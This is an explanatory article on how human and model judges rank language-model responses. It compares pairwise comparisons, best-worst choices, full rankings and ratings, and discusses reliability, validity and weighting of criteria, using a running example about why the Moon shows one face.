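# Ranking Model Responses by Quality: Design, Consistency and What the Rankings Measure

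## What it means to rank model responses

Ranking responses is a way to measure the quality of a language model's output. An annotator, usually a person, reads a prompt (the text a user gives a model) and several responses to it, then orders the responses from best to worst. Often there are only two responses, and the annotator picks the better one. Developers use these judgments to train models and to check whether a new version is better than the last. Public leaderboards use them to rank rival models.

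Responses are ranked because most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. A program can check a sum, but a condolence letter has no single correct text, and nobody can list in advance everything that would make one good. People can still usually recognise a good one when they read it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that models are trained on human judgments because people can recognise good responses that they could not fully specify.

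In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-expert annotators compared 150 pairs of responses. Each pair had one response from a model before a round of training and one from the same model afterwards, and the annotators did not know which was which. They were asked to choose the response that better satisfied the prompt, considering instruction following, completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality. They had to combine these six qualities into a single choice, so an annotator who found one response truer and the other better written had to weigh truth against style.

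### Four responses about the Moon

Suppose a prompt asks why the Moon always shows Earth the same face. The correct explanation is that the Moon takes exactly as long to turn once on its axis as to travel once around Earth, a little over 27 days. The four invented responses below are ranked on accuracy (how much of a true explanation the response gives) and on clarity (how easily an ordinary reader comes away with a definite picture).

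| | Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The Moon turns on its axis once for every trip it makes around Earth. The two motions keep step, so the same side always faces us." | joint 1st | 1st |
| B | "Tidal dissipation has despun the Moon into synchronous rotation; its rotational and orbital periods coincide, which fixes the sub-Earth longitude apart from libration." | joint 1st | 3rd |
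| C | "The Moon doesn't rotate. It sails around Earth without ever turning, and that is why nobody on the ground has seen its far side." | 4th | 2nd |
| D | "This happens because of gravity and the way the Moon and Earth move in relation to each other." | 3rd | 4th |

A criterion is a single quality that an annotator can judge, such as accuracy or clarity. Response A is best on both, so picking a winner is easy. Ranking the other two is harder because B is more accurate but C is clearer, and an annotator asked only "which is better?" could reasonably choose either. If the annotator chooses C, someone reading the record can't tell whether the annotator valued clarity over accuracy or didn't know that the Moon rotates.

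### Ratings and comparisons

In a rating, an annotator scores one response by itself on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and many projects also accept a tie. In a multi-way ranking, one annotator orders three or more responses, and in a best-worst choice, the annotator picks only the best and worst of a small set. These formats overlap. An annotator who orders the Moon responses A, B, D, C has in effect compared all six pairs, and developers often split rankings into pairs before training on them, as Halpern and colleagues note.

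Differences in annotators' leniency can distort ratings but not comparisons. Say a lenient annotator would give A a 5 and C a 4, while a strict one would give A a 3 and C a 2. If the lenient annotator rates only C and the strict one only A, C wins by 4 to 3 even though both would rate A higher. In a comparison, each annotator sees both responses and can only choose between them, so leniency doesn't affect the result. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, count this among the reasons for the method's reliability. However, comparisons also don't measure absolute quality, so if all four responses had denied that the Moon rotates, one of them would still have won.

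Comparing responses does more than remove the effect of raters' leniency, because it can also produce a different order from rating them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1970s psychology finding that people will choose one option over another when they see the two together, then give the rejected option the higher number.

### Where the method came from

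The theory dates from 1927, when Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to explain a finding from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical properties such as weight and shades of grey. A person who compares the same two things repeatedly does not always give the same answer. Thurstone explained this by supposing that the impression an object makes on an observer fluctuates around a usual value, and that the observer picks whichever object makes the stronger impression at that moment. The fluctuations often reverse the choice when the two objects' usual values are close, and almost never when they are far apart, so the share of reversals measures the distance between those values.

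In symbols, the law reads

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two objects on the scale of perceived quality, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. The term x₁₂ comes from the data. It is the point on a standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgments in favour of object 1. If the fluctuations are independent and equally large, and their size serves as the unit, the law shrinks to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂.

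So if annotators prefer A to C in 84% of comparisons, x₁₂ is about 1 and A sits about 1.4 units above C. At 50%, A and C have the same position. At 100%, the formula gives no finite distance, because unanimous judgments show only the order. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, stresses that the scale depends on some overlap between the impressions that different objects make. The Bradley-Terry model, which most projects now use to compute scores, replaces the normal curve with a very similar one that is easier to work with.

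The law is useful for judging prose because it doesn't require the quality being judged to be physically measurable. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later recalled that he found it more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious than which of two weights was heavier. In his 1927 paper, he already had specimens of handwriting and English composition in mind.

Thurstone also acknowledged a weakness in the law. It describes one observer who judges each pair many times. To apply it to a group whose members judge each pair once, Thurstone had to assume that the group's impressions of any one object form a single bell curve. Thurstone thought this safe so long as the group "is not split in some curious way", but came to doubt it for matters of taste, giving artichokes and oysters as examples. Annotators reading response C may well be split over its quality. Those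 who know that the Moon rotates will think it bad, those who don't will think it excellent, and few will be in between.

The law's equation has no ratings in it, but modern users often take the law to mean that people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate. Jones and Davies, for example, describe it this way. The claim may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

British exam boards took up paired comparison in the 1990s to check whether the same grade meant the same thing at different boards. Judges read two scripts from the same grade boundary at different boards and said which was the better performance. Bramley's chapter reports that they found the work tedious, and also describes a variant in which judges put several scripts in order at once. Examiners still work this way. *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks* (Gill, 2022)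 examines exercises in which they order scripts after the organisers have removed the marks. The method has spread well beyond exams, and *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) collects 101 datasets from a range of disciplines.

### Three things called a ranking

People who work with model responses use the word "ranking" for three different objects, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

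A ranking can be a single annotator's order for the responses to a single prompt, such as A, B, D, C. Developers use these rankings to train a reward model, a program that learns to predict which responses people will prefer and gives each response a score. They then adjust the language model so that it writes higher-scoring responses.

Another is the pooled order, which combines several annotators' rankings of the same responses. Suppose five annotators rank the responses to the Moon prompt. Two care most about accuracy and answer A, B, D, C. Two care most about clarity and answer A, C, B, D. The fifth is an astronomer who enjoys the technical detail and answers B, A, C, D. If the majority decides each pair, A beats B by 4 to 1, B beats C by 3 to 2, C beats D by 3 to 2, and the remaining pairs are unanimous. The pooled order is A, B, C, D, which none of the five gave. It puts the false response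 above the vague one, although both sides had reasons for their choice and one annotator decided the result. Real pools are often smaller. The training prompts in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, had between two and six annotators each, with a median of two.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual training method treats disagreement among annotators as noise around one shared opinion. If annotators want different things, combining their judgments is more like holding an election, and the result depends on the voting rule.

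The remaining kind of ranking orders models over many prompts. If four different models wrote the Moon responses, each comparison also counts as a win or a loss for a model, and a model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous responses, publishes a ranking of this kind based on those votes. The ranking describes an average over the prompts used, so the model that wrote response C could rank near the top regardless of how that response ranked. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of the prompts in a large set of Arena votes concerned programming, and that the order of the models changed from topic to topic.

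A judge can disagree with voters about many single responses and still rank the models in nearly the same order. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) took 4,000 Arena votes on nine models and had five language models judge the same pairs of responses. They compared the verdicts with the votes using kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The median kappa was low, at 0.22. Yet two of the five judges each ranked the nine models in an order that differed from the voters' order on only 2 of the 36 possible pairs. Both judges had disagreed with many individual votes, but the disagreements largely cancelled out over the roughly one hundred comparisons for each pair of models that the data covered.

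A judge's errors can't be counted on to cancel out. Another judge in the same study, GPT-6 Luna, ranked 15 of the 36 pairs in the opposite order from the voters. It strongly favoured one company's models, and adding more comparisons doesn't remove that kind of bias.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The same annotator may repeat it on another day, or a different group of annotators may repeat it. In an example from Jones and Davies, two groups independently compared the same 18 test answers, and the two resulting sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90.

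Validity is how far a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture, and a reliable ranking can lack it. If every annotator prefers C to B, today and next month, because C reads so well, the ranking is perfectly reliable but wrong as a measure of accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Each will pass any test of consistency, but their judgments measure different things under the same name. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, similarly argues that when all the judges on a panel see the same distorted material, high agreement shows only that they share the distortion. An unreliable measurement, however, cannot be valid, because a measurement that changes at every repetition cannot be tracking anything. *Do Psychometric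 Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore calls high reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition of high validity.

Testing validity requires evidence from outside the rankings. In one study that Jones and Davies cite, judges compared students' answers to an open-ended mathematics test. The students' mathematics grades predicted their scores, but their English grades did not, so the judges were apparently responding to the mathematics rather than the writing. For the Moon responses, the outside evidence is astronomy. Agreement with other people's votes is a weaker check. In Han and Kim's study, the two judges that matched the votes best were small, cheap models, ahead of two larger models from Anthropic. Han and Kim take this to mean that the small models' preferences are closer to those of Arena users, but decline to conclude that their verdicts are more correct.

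The meaning of a ranking also depends on what the annotator's judgment is supposed to represent. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' standards to cases the designers don't have time to judge, annotators who supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, and annotators who have a say in how the system should behave because they represent the public. Agreement is a good sign when there is one standard or one fact to converge on, but Coyne argues that there is no particular reason to expect it when annotators represent a population whose views differ. A single vote between B and C combines a question of fact (whether the Moon rotates) with what is largely a question of taste (how much technical detail an explanation should carry).

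## Choosing between pairs, full rankings and ratings

The designer of a ranking task has to choose how annotators will judge responses such as the Moon responses B and C. Ratings, pairwise comparisons, best-worst choices and full rankings differ in how much the annotator has to read and how many comparisons that reading produces.

### What each format yields

A full ranking of K responses gives a comparison for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs among them. Ranking the four Moon responses therefore gives 6 comparisons, and ranking nine responses gives 36. Ranking is attractive mainly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses.

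With four responses, a best-worst choice settles five of the six pairs that a full ranking would settle. If the annotator picks A as best and C as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and D beat C. Only the order of B and D remains unknown. In general, with K responses, the best wins K−1 pairs and the worst loses K−1. One pair is counted twice, because it contains both the best and the worst, so the choice settles 2K−3 pairs. The share falls as the set grows, to 7 of 10 pairs for five responses and 15 of 36 for nine.

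A single rating doesn't show which of two responses is better. If one annotator rates all four responses, however, comparing the ratings gives a rough ranking with ties. Rating nine responses on a five-point scale will always leave at least four pairs tied, because there are more responses than points. But ratings also measure absolute quality.

| Format | Responses to read | Pairs settled | Pairs per response read |
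|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best-worst choice among four | 4 | 5 of 6 | 1.25 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 6 of 6 | 1.5 |
| Best-worst choice among nine | 9 | 15 of 36 | 1.7 |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 36 of 36 | 4 |

Ranking responses together takes much less reading than comparing them in pairs. Comparing all six pairs of Moon responses one pair at a time would take 12 readings, because each of the four responses appears in three pairs. Ranking them takes 4. For nine responses, comparing every pair would take 72 readings and ranking takes 9.

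But each ranking also takes more work than a single comparison. If the responses are 300 words long and the annotator reads 240 words a minute, a pair takes two and a half minutes to read and a set of nine takes more than eleven. By the ninth response the annotator may have forgotten the first and need to reread it, so the table understates the work in a long ranking.

### Why six pairs are not six votes

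The table also makes rankings look more informative than they are, because the pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. An annotator who believes that the Moon doesn't rotate might rank the responses C, D, A, B. Splitting that ranking gives six pairs, and in four of them C or D beats A or B because of the same false belief. If the annotator learned that the Moon rotates, all four would probably reverse. Four different annotators, each judging one of those pairs, would be much less likely to all make that mistake.

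The pairs in a ranking are also logically dependent. Six separate yes-or-no answers can come out in 64 ways, but four responses have only 24 possible orders. The other 40 combinations all contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating D and D beating A. Separate comparisons can reveal such cycles in an annotator's preferences, but a ranking can't express them. With nine responses, an annotator who sorts efficiently needs at most 19 comparisons, and the remaining 17 or more pairs follow from those.

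Whether the pairs from one ranking count as independent judgments matters most when someone calculates a margin of error. A hundred rankings of nine responses produce 3,600 pairs. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of independent judgments, so treating every pair as independent gives a margin one-sixth as wide as counting each ranking as a single judgment. The right margin is usually somewhere in between.

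### InstructGPT's rankings

In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, annotators compared two outputs at a time. OpenAI wanted to collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, so it had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produces 6 to 36 pairs, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

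At first they shuffled the pairs together and trained the reward model on them as if they were unrelated. The model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples too closely and predicting new preferences poorly. They suggest this happened because responses were repeated across pairs. A response from a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so a single pass could adjust the model to that response eight times.

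They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in one training step. For each prompt, the model minimises

loss = −[2 / K(K−1)] × Σ log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the model's score for the preferred response in a pair, r₂ is its score for the other response, σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability, and the sum runs over all the pairs from that prompt. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.88 and the pair adds only 0.13 to the sum. If it scores 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from outweighing a prompt with four. The method is also cheaper, because the model has to process each response only once. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on preferences that the model had not seen in training.

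Grouping the pairs this way stopped the overfitting, but the pairs were as correlated as before, so the data still amounted to tens of thousands of rankings rather than a million separate opinions. The project used ratings as well as rankings. When evaluating the finished models, annotators rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts.

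Most developers have since gone back to pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) note in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that since 2022 and 2023 most projects have trained their reward models only on choices between two responses. Arena's voters also choose between two responses, as did the annotators in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*. Developers often justify using pairs by saying that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

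### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

The best-known evidence for best-worst scaling comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. They asked online workers how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were, about half of them single words and half short phrases. For the ratings, twenty workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For the best-worst choices, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, picking the most positive and the most negative. A term's score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Each format used about 64,000 annotations.

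Kiritchenko and Mohammad then measured split-half reliability. They divided each format's annotations at random into two halves, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer annotations, and best-worst choices needed 30% as many annotations as ratings to reach 0.95.

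The gap was also much wider on 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "not hurt", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and only 0.17 for ratings. Workers seem to have been unsure where such a phrase belongs on a scale, although they could still say whether it was more positive than three others. When workers rated the same term twice, 37% of the ratings changed, and changes were more common when more time had passed between the two ratings.

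However, the experiment matched the formats on the number of annotations, and a best-worst annotation takes more work than a rating. The annotator has to read four terms and make two decisions, instead of reading one term and making one decision. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite a measurement that best-worst choices take about 4.5 times as long as putting items into categories. That figure comes from a different task, but if it held here, the saving would disappear, because 30% as many best-worst annotations would take about 1.35 times as long to collect as the full set of ratings.

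Han and colleagues also ran an experiment on Amazon product reviews. They sorted 4,000 reviews from most negative to most positive through repeated rounds of best-worst choices, then looked for a cheaper method that gave similar results. Moving a slider along a scale worked well. On 100 reviews, the average of ten slider ratings correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. Han and colleagues concluded that researchers with large collections can comfortably use sliders.

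Both studies asked how positive a text was, which is an easier question than how good a response is. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested the formats on 720 chatbot conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two candidate responses. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course, who rated every response from 1 to 5. At a different time, the annotators saw the same responses in pairs, chose the better one or neither, and said how large the difference was. Two annotators judged each item.

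Annotators agreed with each other about equally in both formats. The kappa between annotators was 0.38 when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out each annotator's preference from the two ratings, and 0.40 when annotators compared the responses directly. On the finer scores, agreement was slightly higher for the ratings themselves (0.48) than for comparisons that included the size of the difference (0.43).

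The same annotator rated both responses to a prompt, so differences in leniency between annotators didn't distort the ratings. Ratings would probably have done worse if a different annotator had rated each response. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, which would have lowered agreement in either format.

More surprisingly, an annotator's own ratings and direct comparison agreed for only 60% of the pairs. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, but in 12% of cases the annotator preferred one response when rating and the other when comparing. The conversations on which annotators disagreed with each other were also mostly different in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats measure related but different things. If so, a project that changes format halfway through can't simply merge its old and new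 data.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three ways of having professional translators judge news articles translated from Chinese to English and from English to German. In the first, the translators saw a single translation and marked each error with its type and severity. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better and whether it was much better, or called a tie. The same three translators judged each translation in every set-up.

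| | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Choice only, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa. They are low everywhere, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. Choosing without marking errors barely improved agreement. Its advantage was speed, and it agreed with the other set-ups on which system was better in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

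Marking errors side by side produced the largest gain in agreement, but only in one language pair, and Song and colleagues say the improvement among these experts was not significant. The effect on consistency was much clearer. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Many of the differences between the separately judged translations therefore arose because a translator caught a mistake in one and missed it in the other. This probably also explains why ties were rarer when translators worked on one translation at a time.

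### Ranking five translations at once

The same field had already used multi-way ranking for about a decade. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems. In 2006 its annotators rated fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. According to Song and colleagues, the organisers switched to ranking in 2007 because they wanted better agreement.

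*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) describes how the ranking worked in 2010. An annotator saw a sentence, a reference translation by a human, and the outputs of five systems. The annotator ranked each output from 1 to 5, with ties allowed, and the organisers split the result into ten pairs. Occasionally one of the five outputs was secretly the human translation, which helped catch annotators who were clicking at random.

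Agreement was modest. Across eight translation directions, the average kappa was 0.49 between annotators and 0.65 between an annotator's first and second attempts at the same ranking. Leaving out the easy comparisons with the human translation lowered these figures to about 0.44 and 0.60. *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, by Lommel, Popović and Burchardt, lists kappas between 0.25 and 0.49 for the following three years. Bojar and colleagues found a case in which two systems had produced identical Czech sentences. One annotator, who ranked the set twice, put the two copies 2nd and 5th the first time and 5th and 4th the second.

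Showing annotators two translations instead of five doesn't resolve disagreements about which kinds of mistakes are worse. Bojar and colleagues asked six people to compare two competing systems' translations of 63 sentences. The kappas between annotators averaged about 0.41, and all six gave the same verdict on only 24% of the sentences. One system won 125 judgments and the other 118. One made mistakes in grammar and the other in word choice, and people differed over which kind was worse.

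Researchers also had a long argument about how to turn the pairs into a ranking of systems. The official score was the share of comparisons that a system won or tied. Bojar and colleagues pointed out that this rewards a system for resembling its rivals, because similar outputs often tie. In the English-to-Czech contest, one system beat another by 65.6% to 62.1% when ties counted as wins, but lost by 45.0% to 49.4% when only outright wins counted. They recommended leaving ties out. They also noted that a system's score fell if it happened to be compared often with the human translation, and rose if it was compared with a poor competitor.

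Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, argued that all of these scores share a deeper fault, because they compare systems that faced different opponents on different sentences. Lopez proposed choosing the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. Over 25 contests from 2010 and 2011, that method's orders contradicted 396 judgments in total, against 1,140 for the official score and 979 for the score that leaves out ties. More than half of the contests still contained cycles, so no order could agree with every majority. Lopez saw no sensible order for the most tangled contest, the 2010 French-to-English one with 24 systems.

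Lopez also listed reasons to doubt the statistics behind the published results. The pairs came from larger rankings, the sentences came in runs of three from the same document, and annotators judged some sets more than once by design. The judgments are therefore not fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent judgments would.

In 2016 the WMT organisers tried direct ratings, in which annotators scored one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The resulting order of systems was close to the one from the rankings, and in 2017 ratings became the main method. According to Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, ratings can show how close a good system comes to a perfect translation, which rankings can't. They were also supposed to end the unfairness of a system's output being shown next to that of a strong or weak rival.

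Correcting for lenient and strict annotators made the ratings unfair in a different way. The organisers converted each rating into its distance from that annotator's own average, measured in standard deviations. In an example from Knowles, an annotator gives four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75, so a rating of 50 becomes 0. If the four ratings are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the same 50 becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. The correction assumes that every annotator sees work of similar quality. This became less true from 2019, when annotators began to rate whole documents and each saw a more uneven mix of systems. In simulations with the real data, adding or removing a very good or very bad system could change the order of the others.

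Ratings were also unreliable at the top of the scale. Song and colleagues report that as the systems improved, 0-to-100 ratings wrongly placed excellent human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced the detailed error marking that Song and colleagues later tested side by side.

### From sentences to chatbot responses

A chatbot response is often hundreds of words long, while the median sentence in the 2010 contests had 20 words. The translation results suggest that longer texts are harder to judge. Bojar and colleagues found reasonable agreement between annotators only for sentences of up to about ten words, and advised showing fewer translations at once when the sentences are long. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement on the shortest passages when translators judged two outputs side by side. They expect that comparing more than two would increase mental load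 and might lower agreement, but they didn't test this.

On the other hand, responses to a prompt can differ much more than translations of a sentence. Two translations are meant to convey the same meaning, whereas one chatbot response may answer the question and another may be based on a misunderstanding of it. Differences this large are easy to see even in a long text.

The InstructGPT figures don't suggest that agreement drops sharply when annotators rank more responses. Its annotators ranked up to nine responses and agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, close to the values for the WMT rankings and to the 0.40 that Dsouza and Kovatchev found for pairs. The comparison is rough because the annotators, prompts and models all differed. None of these studies had the same people judge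 the same long responses both in pairs and in larger sets.

Ratings can be unreliable too. Han and colleagues' sliders worked well on product reviews, but when they used them on replies in conversations, the correlation between annotators was only about 0.3. A review's sentiment is usually clear from its wording, while judging a reply is partly a matter of taste.

The problems with combining judgments have little to do with length, so they should apply fully to long responses. A chatbot that is often compared with strong rivals will lose more often than its quality warrants, and one that resembles its rivals will tie more often. Long responses may also add cycles, because they give annotators more qualities to weigh against each other.

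Long responses do strengthen one argument for ranking, which is that an annotator needs to check each response only once. If annotators have to look up the facts in each response, checking takes most of their time. An annotator who has checked all four Moon responses can order them quickly. If the four responses are sent out as six pairs, each to a different person, three people have to check each response.

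### Which format to use

Ratings are the right choice for deciding whether responses are good enough, for example before releasing a model. They are also convenient when new models will be added later, because annotators can rate the new responses without going back to the old ones. It helps to have the same annotator rate every response to a prompt, so that the annotator's leniency doesn't affect how those responses compare, and to give all annotators a similar mix of good and bad responses.

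Pairs are the safest choice for long responses, for annotators with little training and for comparing two models of similar quality. They are quick to judge, and they are the only format here that can reveal cycles in an annotator's preferences. They take much more annotation time when each prompt has many responses. If the annotators are experts and the reasons for a choice matter, it may be worth 20% more time to have them also mark errors in both responses. Other designs mix the formats, such as RankME, which combines relative judgments with a continuous scale.

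Best-worst choice works best with many short items, such as the words and phrases in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study. It also suits a developer who wants one clearly good and one clearly bad response to each prompt and doesn't care about the order in between, which is usually the hardest part to judge. In sets much larger than four or five, it leaves the order of most pairs unknown.

Full ranking makes sense when trained annotators judge several responses to the same prompt and spend most of their time reading or checking each response. Ranking sets of four already yields three times as many pairs per response read as separate comparisons do, so sets as large as nine are seldom needed. Whether to spend a budget on more responses or more prompts is a separate question. A project can test whether ranking is worthwhile with a short pilot in which the same annotators rank some sets and compare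 pairs from others, measuring both time taken and agreement. If the rankings are then split into pairs, the project should record which ranking each pair came from, because otherwise the six pairs from one ranking of four can't be distinguished from six separate judgments.

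## Writing the criteria and the instructions

Annotators need to know what "better" means, whichever format a project uses. The designer can ask for one overall judgment and let each annotator decide how to weigh accuracy, clarity and other qualities, or ask for a separate ranking on each criterion.

### One overall judgment or several

An overall judgment is quick and usually produces a winner. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and the UK talk to two anonymous models side by side, then compare them on four criteria and choose an overall winner. Participants could call a tie on any of these judgments. They did so in only 10% of the overall judgments, but in 65% of the judgments of trust, ethics and safety. One explanation Petrova and colleagues offer is that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences in safety.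 A separate criterion is worth asking about only if the prompts can produce responses that differ on it.

Judging each criterion separately shows where a model is strong. In the same study, Grok 3 came 2nd of 28 models on task performance and reasoning but 8th on communication style, a difference that an overall rank can't show. A developer can also change the criteria's weights later without collecting new data. Separate judgments take more work, especially if annotators judge each criterion in a different session and have to reread the responses.

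### Defining accuracy and clarity

A one-word criterion such as "accuracy" or "clarity" is too vague. Annotators may disagree about whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy, or whether a false explanation can be clear.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes unusually full guidelines for an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, which included completeness, and on clarity, with a description of every level. The guidelines also cover how to weigh several errors. Suppose someone asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, which Spain won in Berlin on 14 July. One response names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, and the other gets both right but names England. The response naming Spain should rank higher, even though it has more errors, because the user asked about the winner.

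For the Moon responses, instructions along these lines would be enough:

- Accuracy: find the response's answer to the question and check whether it is true. A true and complete answer beats a vague one, and a vague one beats a false one. Compare side details only if the main answers are equally good. Ignore the style.
- Clarity: imagine an adult with no training in the subject who reads the response once. How well could that person explain its answer to someone else? Ignore whether the answer is true. If the person would fail with both responses, prefer the one that would make sense after a look in the dictionary.

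The four responses keep the same ranks under these instructions. C comes second for clarity because its explanation is easy to repeat, even though it is false. B ranks above D because a dictionary would make B understandable but leave D just as vague.

The clarity test has to be demanding because models rarely write badly. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a project on AI-written feedback for students, clarity scores clustered near the top of the scale, so they barely distinguished the pieces of feedback.

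### Three weighting rules

Someone still has to combine the two criteria. Three common rules put the Moon responses in three different orders.

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first, with clarity only breaking ties | A, B, D, C |
| Equal weight, adding the two ranks | A, B, C, D |
| Annotator's discretion, for an annotator who cares most about clarity | A, C, B, D |

In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators put correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise tied. This rule keeps false but attractive responses from winning. But if annotators apply it strictly, a trivial slip can decide the result. If A also gave the length of the Moon's orbit as 25 days, B would win, although most readers would still learn more from A. The instructions can prevent this with a rule that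 two responses count as equally accurate unless the difference would mislead the reader about what they asked.

Even when the criteria have equal weight, the result depends on how annotators score each one. Adding the ranks gives C a total of 6 (4th for accuracy, 2nd for clarity) and D a total of 7 (3rd and 4th), so C wins. But ranks don't show the size of the gaps, and the gap in accuracy between a vague answer and a false one is large. If an annotator instead gave C a 1 for accuracy and a 4 for clarity, and D a 3 and a 2, the two would tie at 5.

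Annotators also find it difficult to weight criteria in their heads. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), crowd workers had to choose the answer that better matched a "preference vector" of 0.7071 for helpfulness and 0.7071 for verbosity, meaning equal weight. Probably no one could apply those numbers while reading. A developer who wants exact weights would do better to collect a separate judgment on each criterion and calculate the weighted result afterwards.

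Discretion suits cases that nobody foresaw, but it makes the results hard to interpret. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which response each of 21 principles favoured in two public datasets of human choices. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of the pairs, where annotators had to use their own judgment. When at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other, annotators still chose the unfavoured response in 29% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the second. These figures suggest that a developer can't safely assume which standard annotators applied in making such choices. They don't prove carelessness, because GPT-4o may have misjudged some cases and the annotators had never seen the 21 principles.

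Many real guidelines mix the rules. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to prioritize overall helpfulness over correctness, and correctness over clarity. An annotator's general impression therefore came before the more specific criteria.

### The halo effect

Separate criteria only help if annotators can judge each one independently. Often they can't, because of the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a later definition of it as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". An annotator who dislikes B's jargon may start to doubt its facts, and one who enjoys C may not think to check it. The effect is especially likely to distort accuracy ratings, because annotators notice style immediately but need effort to check facts.

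*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested whether a different task design could keep judges from conflating criteria. The study used 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Three crowd workers judged each output on informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the data), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it) and overall quality.

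The workers used three formats. The first was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed score and a worker who thinks an output is twice as good gives it twice that score. The third, RankME, used the same kind of open-ended scale but had workers score the systems' outputs relative to one another. Workers judged the three criteria either in a single task or in separate tasks. In the separate task for naturalness, they didn't see the data.

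The table gives agreement between workers as an intra-class correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. The first figure in each cell is for criteria judged together, the second for criteria judged separately.

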